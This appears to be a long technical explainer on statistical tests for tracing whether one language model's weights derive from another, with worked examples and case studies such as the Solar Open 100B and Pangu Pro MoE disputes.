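Similarity scores were misleading for two of these models. Tail exponents suggested that LLaMA-7B was related to Llama-2-7B, but none of the three tests found evidence that the two share weights. The *HuRef* invariants suggested that Llemma-7B was only distantly related to Llama-2-7B. By Zhu and colleagues' count, Llemma-7B had 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of what Llama-2 itself received, but it kept enough of the original order for the tests to detect.

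Comparing the models' predictions was much less reliable. CodeLlama's next-token probabilities differ more from Llama-2's than those of the independent LLaMA-7B and Amber do.

The tests also work on larger models. Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the company Mistral, matched Llama-2-70B with a p-value below $10^{-307}$. Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same layout, gave a p-value of 0.57.

False matches seem most likely when two independent models have almost everything in common. To test such a case, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the 7B OLMo design on the same dataset, using different starting weights and data orders. They compared them after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. Hidden-unit matching gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.82, so the shared data and design did not cause a false match.

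An owner who has kept a record of the order of the training data can also get exact p-values without the suspect's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that uses a record of every training text and the step at which the owner's model saw it. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of this record. If the training order was random, shuffling the step numbers gives an equally likely record, so shuffled records can replace shuffled models in the test. The suspect can be a model that only answers queries, or even a piece of text.

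### A test that tolerates reordering

A person who steals a model can evade the exact tests by shuffling its hidden units. The tests' false-match rate stays correct, but they can miss the copy because its units no longer line up with the original's. Zhu and colleagues disguised Llama-2-7B with changes that left its output the same, and a test that matched its weights against the original's gave a p-value of 0.52. A high p-value from an exact test is therefore not evidence of independence if the supplier had a reason to hide the model's origin.

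Their more robust test relies on the fact that anyone who reorders the up matrix of a gated feed-forward layer has to reorder the gate matrix in the same way. The test matches the two models' hidden units twice, once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, and checks whether the two matchings agree, so it works whatever order the units are in. For example, if someone moved unit 1 to position 4, both matchings will pair unit 1 with position 4.

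Because of this robustness, the test no longer gives exact p-values. Shuffling the first model changes both matchings in the same way, so every shuffled copy gets the same score as the original and can't serve as a comparison. The formula still produces a number between 0 and 1, but nobody has proved that independent models produce each value equally often. For instance, two independent models that learn from similar text might develop a few similar hidden units, which could match by both gate and up activations and make the number too small.

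In practice the number behaved much like a p-value. It was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 independent pairs and was below $10^{-307}$ for all 69 related pairs. But the 141 pairs come from only 15 combinations of base models, and even 141 truly separate pairs could not confirm an error rate of one in a million. A value of $10^{-300}$ from this test therefore can't be taken as the probability of a false match.

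The two OLMo models gave 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.027 at the four checkpoints. One value as low as 0.027 in four tries isn't very surprising, but it came at the last checkpoint, after 18 billion tokens, which is under 1% of the training that Llama-2 received. Repeating the test with two fully trained models would show whether the value keeps falling.

The test is hard to evade. Zhu and colleagues replaced each of Vicuna-7B's 32 feed-forward layers, one at a time, with a new layer twice as wide, trained from random weights to imitate the original. Every new layer still matched the corresponding layer of Llama-2-7B, with values of $10^{-26}$ or less. They didn't try replacing all the layers at once.

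The disguised Llama-2-7B also matched its original, with a value below $10^{-307}$. The disguise included a rotation of the main vector, which mixes its entries instead of just reordering them. Thakur and Khoury argued that learned normalization weights rule out such a rotation, but Zhu and colleagues make it possible by moving those weights into the matrices that follow. The disguised model's *HuRef* invariants scored at most 0.10 against the original's, about the same as for independent models.

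Some older models, such as GPT-2, have no gate matrix, so Zhu and colleagues first train a gated layer to imitate each model's ordinary feed-forward layer and then compare the two imitations. A fine-tuned GPT-2 matched its parent with a value of $3\times10^{-61}$, while GPT-2 and the original GPT gave 0.36.

### Tracing individual layers

The robust test works on one layer at a time, so it can also show which parts of two models are related. Meta had reported that it made Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues used this "localized testing" to find out which layers Meta had kept. They compared each of the 32 feed-forward layers in the 8B model with each of the 28 in the 3B model and counted a test value below 0.0001 as a match. If the values behave like p-values, the 896 comparisons should produce about 0.09 false matches.

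Each of the 28 layers of the 3B model matched a layer of the 8B model, in the right order. Layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the 8B model had no match. The unmatched layers are six apart, which looks like a deliberate pruning pattern and makes the result more convincing.

Of the 1B model's 16 layers, 13 had a match in the 8B model. Layers 7 to 11 came from layers 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 of the 8B model. If the pattern continued, the three unmatched layers came from layers 24, 27 and 30, but the test did not confirm this.

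Pruning had also cut the hidden units per layer from 14,336 to 8,192. In the first layer of the 3B model, the matching showed that the surviving units came from all over the original layer, not just from its first 8,192 positions.

Localized testing can also reveal partial copying that a single score for the whole model would hide. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model with some layers taken from Mistral-7B. In its first block, the query matrix matched Mistral's with a p-value of about $10^{-189}$, while the gate and up matrices had p-values of 0.52 and 0.72.

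### Token preferences in untrained models

A model's response to meaningless input can also carry traces of its random starting weights. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that untrained transformers are already biased towards some tokens, that which tokens these are depends on the random seed, and that a faint form of this bias remains after training.

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured the preference for particular tokens by giving untrained models sequences of random tokens. If a model predicted all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary equally often, each would be the top prediction 0.002% of the time. A GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights and seed 42 predicted token 23,062 most often, whatever the length of the input. With seed 43, it most often predicted token 20,694, which was the top prediction for 10% of 1,024-token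 inputs. The effect was much weaker in a small LLaMA-2-style model, where no token was the top prediction for more than 0.09% of inputs, and the most common one changed with input length.

The preference starts in the feed-forward layers, because their nonlinear functions treat positive and negative numbers differently. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two unrelated inputs give each hidden unit a random value with mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, the average value is 0.40 and the average square is 0.5, so the expected cosine between the two inputs' vectors is no longer 0 but

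$$\frac{0.40^2}{0.5}\approx\frac1\pi\approx0.32$$

A second layer of this kind raises the cosine to 0.49, and it approaches 1 as more layers are added. With a symmetric function such as tanh, the cosine stays at 0.

Attention makes the effect stronger. In an untrained model, it roughly averages the vectors of all the tokens so far, which keeps what they have in common and cancels much of the rest. If the vectors have passed through one ReLU layer, averaging $T$ of them gives a cosine between two unrelated sequences of

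$$\frac{T}{T+\pi-1}$$

or 0.98 for 128 tokens. These calculations leave out the residual connections, which weaken the effect. In a complete 12-layer GPT-2-style model, the final vectors of unrelated inputs had an average cosine of 0.46. It fell to 0.25 without the attention layers and to almost 0 without the feed-forward layers.

The final vectors therefore all lean in one direction, which depends on the starting weights. The last matrix gives high scores to tokens that lie in that direction. In 76 of 100 untrained models, the token that best fitted the shared direction was also the one predicted most often.

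### The SeedPrint test

Training changes the predictions so much that simply counting favourite tokens no longer works. Tong and colleagues instead check whether two models react to the same random inputs in a similar way:

1. Give both models the same random inputs. These are sequences of random vectors that take the place of token embeddings, so the inputs can't resemble any training text.
2. Record each model's output, either as a score for every token or as the entries of the final vector. Find the entries with the lowest averages in each model and keep those that are on both lists.
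3. For each of these entries, compute the correlation between the two models' values across all the inputs.
4. Compare the correlations with those from two tables of random numbers. If they are significantly higher (p < 0.01), conclude that the models share an origin.

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which is the number of input pairs the two models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one model gives three inputs the values 1, 2 and 3 and the other gives them 1, 3 and 2, the models agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

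Tong and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only about 0.006 between an untrained model and its trained version. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone makes Kendall's tau between unrelated lists vary by about 0.0067, so the test can't detect a correlation this small from a single entry and has to pool many. The average over 50 entries varies by only about 0.0009 if the entries are independent, and the observed 0.006 is more than six times that.

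It is also less exact than the shuffling tests, because it uses tables of random numbers to approximate independent models. Li and colleagues checked this approximation on about 2,500 pairs of untrained models with different seeds, and the correlations closely followed a bell curve centred on zero. Trained models could be different, since training on similar text might make them respond similarly even to random input.

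Li and colleagues revised the test to use the entries with the highest averages instead of the lowest. But their p-values for the LLaMA-style models are identical to those in the 2025 paper, so it's unclear which version of the test produced them. The 2026 results should not count as a second confirmation.

The test doesn't protect against disguised copies. If an adversary reorders the entries of a copied model's main vector, the copy receives the same random vectors in the wrong order. This amounts to giving it different inputs, so the correlation should disappear.

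### Experiments with seeds and training stages

Tong and colleagues trained 12-layer LLaMA-style and Qwen-style models from four seeds each, on about 10 billion tokens of web text. The main results for the LLaMA-style models, using the final vector and a t-test, were:

| Comparison | p-values |
|---|---|
| Untrained models with different seeds | 0.36 to 0.68 |
| Untrained model and its own trained version | $4\times10^{-10}$ to 0.0006 |
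| Untrained model and a trained model with another seed | 0.035 to 0.43 |

The trained models had all seen the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their seed. The test also identified each model's descendants when the researchers used intermediate checkpoints as the starting point, with p-values below 0.01 in every case.

At the 0.01 threshold, the test made no errors in these comparisons, but some of the p-values for unrelated models look too low. Of the eight comparisons in the last row of the table and its Qwen counterpart, three gave p-values below 0.04. If the p-values were exact, this would happen less than 1% of the time. The token scores gave no such low values for these pairs. The sample is small, but it is a reason to be cautious about final-vector results only just below 0.01.

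On released models, the signal weakens with further training. Against Llama-2-7B, the p-value was about $10^{-96}$ for Vicuna, 0.0005 for Meditron-7B (48 billion further tokens) and 0.002 for CodeLlama (500 billion further tokens). Hidden-unit matching still gave a p-value below $10^{-307}$ for CodeLlama, so it is the better choice for an undisguised model of the same shape. On LeafBench, SeedPrint had an AUC of 0.992, similar to the best weight fingerprints.

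### Where rival methods failed

SeedPrint's advantage should be greatest early in training, when the weights are still changing fast. Tong and colleagues used four other methods to compare untrained LLaMA-style models with their trained versions, and counted a similarity below 0.8 as a miss. All four methods missed every pair, with scores of 0.58 for the flattened weight cosine, 0.33 to 0.38 for REEF, about 0.19 for the *HuRef* invariants, and −0.34 to 0.15 for the standard-deviation fingerprint.

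The same happened when they took a model trained on web text and continued training it on computer code. For comparison, they gave the same further training to a model with a different seed:

| Method | True descendant | Model with another seed |
|---|---|---|
| SeedPrint, p-value | $3\times10^{-69}$ | 0.83 |
| Flattened weight cosine | 0.585 | 0.301 |
| *HuRef* invariants | 0.123 | 0.026 |
| REEF | 0.557 | 0.580 |
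| Standard-deviation fingerprint | 0.489 | 0.445 |

REEF fails here because it gives the unrelated model the higher score. The standard-deviation fingerprint barely separates the true descendant from the unrelated model, and it also gave an unrelated model 0.95 when the further training used children's stories. But the weight cosine and the *HuRef* invariants are clearly higher for the true descendant. They count as failures only because 0.8 is the wrong threshold for models that have changed this much. A permutation test uses no fixed threshold and might well have detected these pairs, but neither SeedPrint paper compares against one.

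The failures also depend on the architecture. In the Qwen-style models, further training on code left the weight cosine at 0.995 and the invariants at 0.976, so both methods detected the descendant. REEF scored 0.313 and missed it again.

### What a low p-value means

A low p-value from an exact test means that independent starting weights would rarely produce a match as good as the one observed. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the models are related with 99% certainty, because the probability that they are related also depends on how plausible the relationship was beforehand and on how many other models the auditor tried.

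The p-value also doesn't measure how much one model took from the other. Llama-2-7B has over 350,000 hidden units, so either a faint resemblance across all of them or a single copied layer can give an extremely small value. To find out how much the models share, an auditor has to test the layers separately or use a similarity score. Tong and colleagues advise against interpreting differences between p-values below about $10^{-20}$.

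The null hypothesis can also be false even if nobody copied a trained model. If two teams use the same program with the same seed, their models may begin from identical random weights. Both kinds of test could then correctly find a shared origin, but that origin would be only the random initialization. Before making an accusation, an auditor should rule this out by comparing the initialization code and seeds. The tests also can't distinguish a parent and its descendant from two descendants of a common ancestor, or show which model came first.

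Two models that share only training data still satisfy the null hypothesis, but their outputs can be very similar. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared models by the 20 tokens that a late layer favoured after each of 250 prompts. Pythia models of different sizes, trained on identical data but sharing no weights, had an average overlap of 0.48. The average was 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their own base models, and 0.22 for models with no known relationship. Each of the first two groups had only three pairs, but they are enough to show that an overlap of 0.4 or 0.5 does not prove shared weights.

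The seed also affects a model's text. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that text can be traced to the model that produced it even among models trained on exactly the same data, and that a different seed can be enough to cause this. Since shared data can make output similar and a different seed alone can make it differ, an auditor testing for shared starting weights needs access to the weights or to the owner's training record.

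## False matches and missed copies

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed that the Korean company Upstage had derived its new language model, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Solar was one of five entries in a government project to build Korean foundation models, and the rules required each team to train its model from scratch, starting from random weights. Ko had compared the two models' normalization weights and found a similarity of 96.8% in some parts of the models, Asia Business Daily reports.

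Upstage held a public verification session the next day. About 70 people from industry and government attended, and about 2,000 watched online. According to DigitalToday, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints and argued that normalization weights have a high cosine similarity between any two language models. KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage also presented Pearson correlations, which showed no shared pattern between the two models.

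Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. He said that the normalization weights make up only about 0.0004% of Solar, or roughly 400,000 of its 100 billion weights, and that the remaining 99.9996% is completely different from other models. The percentage shows how little of the model Ko had examined, but it is not evidence about the rest. Kim also pointed out that only about 80,000 of the 196,000 tokens in Solar's vocabulary are also in the other model's. That is 41% of Solar's vocabulary, but 53% of the other model's 150,000 tokens. A developer can also give a copied model a new tokenizer, so a low overlap is weak evidence that the weights are new.

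Ko apologized on 3 January for publishing the claim without checking it more rigorously. On 15 January the government let Upstage advance to the second round, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports.

### Centering and control pairs

Sionic AI also published a revised analysis, which traces the mistake to the effect described earlier, that largely positive weights inflate the cosine. Subtracting each list's average first, or centering, removes the effect, as this example shows:

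$$a=(0.9,\,1.1,\,0.9,\,1.1)\qquad b=(0.9,\,0.9,\,1.1,\,1.1)$$

The products add up to 4.00 and each list has a squared length of 4.04, so the cosine is 4.00/4.04, or 0.99. Subtracting the average, which is 1 for both lists, leaves $(-0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$ and $(-0.1, -0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$. Two of the four products are now positive and two are negative, so they cancel and the cosine is 0. The cosine after centering is the Pearson correlation.

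For two lists with the same average and the same spread, there is a simple formula that connects the two scores. If $c$ is the standard deviation divided by the average and $\rho$ is the correlation, then

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{1+\rho c^2}{1+c^2}$$

When $\rho=0$, a spread of 10% gives a cosine of 0.99 and a spread of 18% gives 0.97. Ko's 96.8% is therefore about what we would expect from two unrelated models whose normalization weights vary by 18% around their average.

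Sionic AI recomputed the comparison with centering and added two control pairs. One pair included INTELLECT, a model known to derive from GLM, and the other included Phi, an unrelated model from Microsoft.

| Comparison | Relationship | Centered correlation | Cosine calculated for an 18% spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| INTELLECT and GLM-4.5-Air | Known derivative | 1.0 | 1.00 |
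| Phi | Unrelated | 0.02 | 0.97 |

Each control checks for a different failure. A score of 0.01 for the derivative would have meant that the measurement was too insensitive to find a copy, and a score of 0.9 for Phi would have meant that it gives false matches. The derivative scores 1.0 and Phi scores 0.02, so Solar, at 0.01, clearly belongs with the unrelated model. A single unrelated control could have prevented the mistake in Ko's first analysis, even without centering, because the control's cosine would have been similarly high.

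A few days later, developers found a real match between the vision encoder in another entry, Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, and an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen series. (A vision encoder turns images into vectors that a language model can process.) Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reports a cosine of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of 98.98%, so centering hardly lowers the score. Naver acknowledged that it had adapted a Qwen encoder but said it had developed the language model itself, which a comparison of encoders can't confirm or refute. The government found that the entry met the performance standard but not the independence standard. According to DigitalToday, the ministry called starting from fresh weights "the basic condition" for an independent model.

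A low centered correlation doesn't prove that two models are independent. If somebody copied a model and reordered the entries of its main vector, the normalization weights would have the same values in a different order. Their average would stay the same, so the plain cosine would still be high, but the centered correlation would fall to about 0. Solar's correlation of 0.01 therefore removes the evidence for copying but doesn't rule out a disguised copy. Ruling that out requires the training logs and tests on the large matrices.

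### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Shortly after Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, a group called HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had made it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Centering alone wouldn't settle the dispute, because the score used in it was already a centered correlation.

Pangu is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each block has many small feed-forward layers, called experts, instead of one large one, and sends each token to only a few of them. Developers can train such a model from scratch or "upcycle" an ordinary model by copying its feed-forward weights into the experts and training further. Upcycling can leave the attention matrices unchanged, so they are a good place to look for evidence of a parent model.

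*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes HonestAGI's method, which works much like the Trace score described earlier. For each model, it computes the standard deviation of the weights in every layer's query, key, value and output matrices, which gives four curves of standard deviation against depth. The score is the average correlation between the two models' matching curves.

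The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the key, 0.939 for the value and 0.973 for the output, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves for the two models' feed-forward layers also looked very similar. Yoon and colleagues checked the method on derivatives of known origin. One of these, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, still had attention curves resembling those of the smaller Qwen model from which its developers had upcycled it.

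Huawei denied the claim, saying that it trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips and did not continue training another company's model, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Huawei also said parts of the code came from other open-source models, with the required licence notices. Many developers build on each other's code, which is different from sharing weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but that doesn't show whether the analysis was right.

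There are good reasons to take the score seriously. All four attention matrices supported the same conclusion, and the average was higher than for most models within the Qwen family. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) also report in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* that the method correctly classified 99.6% of comparisons on LeafBench, the benchmark of derived and unrelated models introduced earlier.

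Yoon and colleagues found correlations from 0.4 to 0.9 between Qwen models, many of which differ in size or generation. If models can reach 0.9 by sharing a developer and a training recipe, 0.927 is only slightly above what is possible without copying, which is a reason not to rely on it. Two companies are less likely to share a recipe, but they may still make similar choices about architecture, initialization and training. As we saw in the previous section, the same method once gave 0.95 for a pair of small models with different seeds.

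Chen and colleagues also found substantial overlap between the scores of independent models and those of different-sized models from one series. They normalized all scores to run from 0 to 1 and set their example threshold at 0.92. That number is very close to Pangu's score, but the two may not be on the same scale. Their result doesn't contradict the 99.6% on LeafBench, which tests whether a method can recognize fine-tuned and otherwise modified copies. That is easier than distinguishing a heavily retrained copy from a model with a similar recipe.

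Depth curves are especially prone to this problem because they can share a trend. Suppose the spread of the weights is 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the four layers of one model, and 1, 2, 4 and 5 in another. The correlation is 0.99, though the curves only have their rise with depth in common. Subtracting the average curve of many independent models would leave only what is unusual about each model. This would be better than subtracting each curve's own average, which doesn't remove the trend.

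The usual p-value for a correlation is misleading here because it is calculated as if every layer were independent evidence, when neighbouring layers often have similar values. A correlation of 0.7 across 40 independent points has a p-value below one in a million. If neighbouring layers are so similar that all 40 carry only as much information as eight independent points, the p-value is about 0.05. Yoon and colleagues call an independent origin extremely improbable, but they don't measure how often independent models with a similar layout reach a correlation of 0.927.

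Several controls could settle the question:

- **Independent models with a similar layout.** The most informative pairs would come from different companies but have a similar number of layers and similar training. If such pairs often exceed 0.9, Pangu's score means little.
- **Upcycled models with long further training.** Huawei reports 13 trillion tokens of training for Pangu. A known upcycled model with trillions of further tokens would show what score to expect from a real derivative.
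- **A comparison of individual weights.** Standard deviations ignore which weight is where. If the attention matrices came from Qwen, they may still resemble Qwen's entry by entry, and a permutation test could give a p-value for the resemblance.
- **The embeddings of shared tokens.** Pangu has a different tokenizer from Qwen. Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei started with random embeddings only for the tokens that didn't match. If so, the embeddings of the tokens that both models have in common should still show a relationship.

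Both models are public, so an outsider can run the last two tests without Huawei's cooperation. The standard deviations alone justify investigating the claim but don't prove it. Huawei's denial is also unproven, since it came without the kind of training record that Upstage presented.

### Matching the family instead of the parent

A similarity score can correctly show that two models are alike even when neither is a fine-tuned version of the other. Models from one series, such as the different sizes of Qwen2.5, tend to share data, architecture and training methods.

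Some methods deliberately count such models as a match. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of activations that rise and fall together. It gives both models the same ten Wikipedia passages and finds 64 such groups in each model using independent component analysis, a technique used in brain imaging. It then compares each group's activity in one model with that of every group in the other, and takes the highest average correlation as the score. Llama-2-7B scored 0.949 against its chat version. Models of different sizes from the Qwen series also matched strongly.

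This is useful for sorting models by family, and the method can compare models of different widths. But a match between separately trained members of one series is a false match if the goal is to detect copied weights. The score is also the highest of 4,096 (64 × 64) correlations, so one similar group is enough to give two models a high score. Running the same search on many pairs of unrelated models would show how high the best of 4,096 tends to be.

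Vision models can resemble each other even when they come from different developers. In *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, Radwan (2026) compared 14 image encoders, including networks trained to label photographs and networks trained to fill in missing parts of an image. Radwan used the 16 directions along which the activations varied most and corrected the CKA scores with Gröger and colleagues' shuffling procedure. The labelling networks and others that learn to tell images apart closely resembled each other, even when their architectures differed. The networks that fill in images were less similar to them.

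The corrected similarity separated models of the same family from unrelated ones with an AUC of 0.92. The fingerprint also survived pruning, quantization and an approximation of fine-tuning, and it always identified the right original. But all three attempts to reconstruct a full family tree scored below 0.5. Radwan concludes that the method "resolves architecture clades, not exact ancestry" (a clade is a branch of the tree).

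These results are consistent with each other if modified copies stay close to their original and all other models in the family are about equally far from it. In that case, an auditor can trace a lightly modified copy to its original if the original is on the list of candidates. If it isn't, the closest candidate may only be a related model with the same architecture.

The fingerprint starts to appear early in training, which also suggests that it reflects the kind of training more than the individual model. When Radwan trained an image classifier from scratch, its activations already had a CKA of 0.58 with the shared directions after five of 50 passes through the data, when its accuracy was only 46%. Its accuracy later reached 76%.

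Independent language models also passed the shuffling test in a small comparison by Radwan. The six models came from five families, so only one of the 15 possible pairs could come from the same family. All 15 pairs had a p-value of 0.005, the lowest possible with 200 shuffles.

### Searching many models

Even a method with a low false-match rate will produce many false matches in a search of a large collection. Suppose an owner searches a collection of 100,000 unrelated models and ten real copies, using a method with a 1% false-match rate. If the method finds all ten copies, it will also return about 1,000 false matches.

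In general, if a share $\pi$ of the models are copies, the method detects a share $s$ of the copies, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the share of matches that are real is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

Detecting more of the copies hardly raises the share of matches that are real when the false-match rate $f$ is this large. On LeafBench, with thresholds set to allow 1% false matches, Zhang and Goldstein report detection rates of 63.4% for REEF, 94.3% for the *HuRef* invariants and 99.2% for the standard-deviation fingerprint. Their own method detected every derived model. In the search above, 0.6% of REEF's matches would be real, compared with 1.0% of the matches from Zhang and Goldstein's method. Lowering the false-match rate to one in 100,000 would help far more, because the owner could then expect about one false match alongside the ten copies.

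A rate that low is hard to demonstrate with similarity scores. If a method makes no errors on 100 independent comparisons, its false-match rate could still be 3%, since at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of making none. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 comparisons without an error, and there aren't nearly enough independently trained language models to do that. The exact tests from the previous section are better suited to a large search, because their p-values are calculated directly instead of estimated from a sample of other models. A p-value of $10^{-300}$ is still overwhelming evidence after 100,000 comparisons. The version with 99 shuffled copies isn't precise enough, since independent models reach its lowest p-value, 0.01, in 1% of cases.

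False matches also tend to come in groups, because most models in a public collection are fine-tuned versions of a much smaller number of base models. If the 100,000 models come from 100 bases with 1,000 versions each, and one base happens to resemble the owner's model, all 1,000 of its versions may match. The false match rate is still 1%, but all 1,000 matches come from a single chance resemblance, so counting them as separate evidence would make the match look far more convincing than it is. It is more efficient to compare the base models first and examine their descendants only if a base matches.

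A second test can shorten the list if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also has a 1% false-match rate and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, it would leave about ten of the 1,000 false matches, along with the ten real copies. Two activation fingerprints may well make the same mistakes, because both can respond to similar training data, so a test of the order of the hidden units would be a better second step after an activation fingerprint.

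Comparing many pairs of models can produce false matches even in a small study. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so at a 5% false-match rate we would expect about three false matches if none of the models were related. Calculating a p-value for the most similar pair as if it were the only pair tested will overstate the evidence. An owner who already had a specific reason to suspect one model, such as a leaked file or an error that both models make in their answers, can start with a much higher probability that a match is real.

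### Reordered copies and changed widths

A missed copy is the opposite error. The invariants and the robust matching test described earlier can detect some copies whose weights have been reordered. Zhang and Goldstein instead work out how the weights were rearranged, then calculate how likely such an arrangement would be by chance.

The method starts with the embeddings of the tokens that both models share, so the models can have different tokenizers. It then finds the rotation $\tilde U$ that brings the two tables of these embeddings, $E$ and $E'$, as close together as possible. This rotation should leave nearly everything in place for an ordinary fine-tuned copy, be close to a pure reordering for a reordered copy, and look random for independent models.

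Next, the method finds the reordering $P$ that is closest to $\tilde U$ and measures their agreement by $T=\operatorname{tr}(P\tilde U^\top)$. With a model of width $d$, perfect agreement gives $T=d$. The p-value is approximately

$$p\approx d!\;e^{-T^2/2}$$

The first factor, $d!$, is the number of possible reorderings, and it corrects for having picked the best one. A search through many models needs the same correction. The second factor is roughly the chance that a random rotation agrees this well with one particular reordering. For a width of 4,096, $d!$ is about $e^{29{,}979}$, but $T$ only has to exceed about 245, or 6% of its value for perfect agreement, for the second factor to be small enough to offset it. The method can therefore recognize a relationship even after further training has obscured it considerably.

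Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method recognizes many, but not all, combinations of changes. It achieved perfect accuracy on LeafBench, but the models there have ordinary modifications, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would detect a copy hidden by someone who had studied it.

### Changed depth

Extending a model can also hide its origin, even unintentionally. For example, the European Open Source AI Index links Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B, which predates the Solar Open dispute, to the smaller Mistral-7B. Developers can make a deeper model like SOLAR-10.7B by repeating some of the original model's layers and training the result further.

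Methods that stretch one model's depth curve to the length of the other's can miss copies with repeated layers. Suppose the values in a four-layer parent are 1, 4, 2 and 3, and a developer repeats the two middle layers, giving a new model with the values 1, 4, 2, 4, 2 and 3. Stretching the parent's curve to six points gives 1, 2.8, 3.6, 2.4, 2.4 and 3. The correlation between the stretched curve and the new model's values is only 0.43, although every layer of the new model is an exact copy of a layer in the parent.

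Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other avoids this problem. The parent's sequence 1, 4, 2, 3 still appears in order in the longer model, with two extra layers in between. GhostSpec's alignment looks for such a sequence, and the localized tests of Zhu and colleagues can match each layer separately. Adding entirely new layers should affect these methods less than it affects a single score for the whole model, because the copied layers can still match. Widening the layers is harder to handle because many weight comparisons need matrices of the same shape. The method in *FNF* avoids this requirement by comparing patterns of activity, but it also matches some models that share only a family.

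### Merged models

Merging creates a different kind of missed copy, in which a test finds the shared base model but can't tell which of its fine-tuned versions were merged. Developers usually merge models that come from the same base, because averaging the weights of unrelated models rarely produces a working one. All the fine-tuned versions of a base have nearly the same weights, so a merged model may score above 0.99 against its real parents and also against dozens of models that weren't part of the merge.

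Subtracting the base model's weights helps here, in the same way that subtracting the average helped with the normalization weights. Let $u$ be the change that one fine-tuning made to the base, and $v$ the change that another made. If a developer averages the two models, the merged model differs from the base by $(u+v)/2$. If $u$ and $v$ have the same length and are perpendicular, then

$$\cos\!\left(u,\tfrac{u+v}{2}\right)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71$$

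A sibling with an unrelated change would score about 0, well below the real parents. Each parent would score 0.58 if three were merged in equal parts, and 0.32 if ten were. The calculation requires the right base model, and further training after the merge lowers the scores. Siblings fine-tuned on similar data may have similar changes, so they also belong among the controls.

### Heavy retraining

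Long further training can greatly lower a copy's similarity score, as it did for Llemma-7B with the *HuRef* invariants. A threshold chosen with lightly fine-tuned models will therefore miss many heavily retrained copies. Testing whether a method can detect such copies requires positive controls that have had a similar amount of further training.

Zhang and Goldstein offer an explanation for why some traces last so long. A transformer gives the same output if we rotate its main vector and adjust all the matrices to match, so the loss doesn't change. Training follows the slope of the loss, and the loss has no slope in the direction of such a rotation. For example, if a model has two weights, 3 and 4, and its loss depends only on the length of the vector $(3,4)$, gradient descent can change the vector's length but not its angle, however long training lasts.

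Adam doesn't follow the slope exactly, because it scales the step for each weight separately. If it reduces both weights by 0.1, the vector becomes $(2.9, 3.9)$ and turns by about a quarter of a degree. The argument is therefore only approximate for most language models. Still, Zhang and Goldstein report very strong matches for models trained further on trillions of tokens with a version of Adam.

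### Why distillation counts as independence

Distillation does not count as a missed copy for a weight test, because a student model that starts from random weights and learns from a teacher's answers contains none of the teacher's weights. The teacher influences the student only through text or output probabilities, which contain no information about the order of the teacher's hidden units. If two teachers gave identical answers but had their units in different orders, the student would turn out exactly the same.

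Under the null hypothesis in the previous section, such a student is independent of its teacher, and Zhang and Goldstein define independence the same way. A test that finds no relationship between the two is therefore correct, even though the teacher played a part in the student's development.

The distinction matters for rules such as the Korean project's. KoreaTechDesk reports that the ministry judges a model's originality by whether it started from random weights and has a complete training record. A model that started from random weights but learned mostly from GLM-4.5-Air's answers could pass every weight test. Whether it should count as independently developed depends on the rules about training data, so a reviewer would have to examine where the data came from.

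Evidence of distillation has to come from the model's behaviour or from records of its training. Similar answers alone are weak evidence. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical responses to open-ended questions. Unusual shared knowledge is stronger evidence. In the Llama3-V case, investigators asked about rare inscriptions on oracle bones, which carry some of the earliest Chinese writing. The original model, MiniCPM, had learned to read them, and an unrelated model would be very unlikely to give the same answers. But a student could learn those answers from its teacher, so a match alone doesn't show that anyone copied the weights.

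## From a match to an ownership claim

A test that finds shared weights shows only that two models are related. Fingerprints help establish only some of the other facts needed for an ownership claim: which model came first, whether both descend from a third, who made the ancestor, and whether its licence allowed the use.

| Question | What a fingerprint can show | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do the models share weights? | A p-value, or a score well above those of independent models | Initialization code and seeds |
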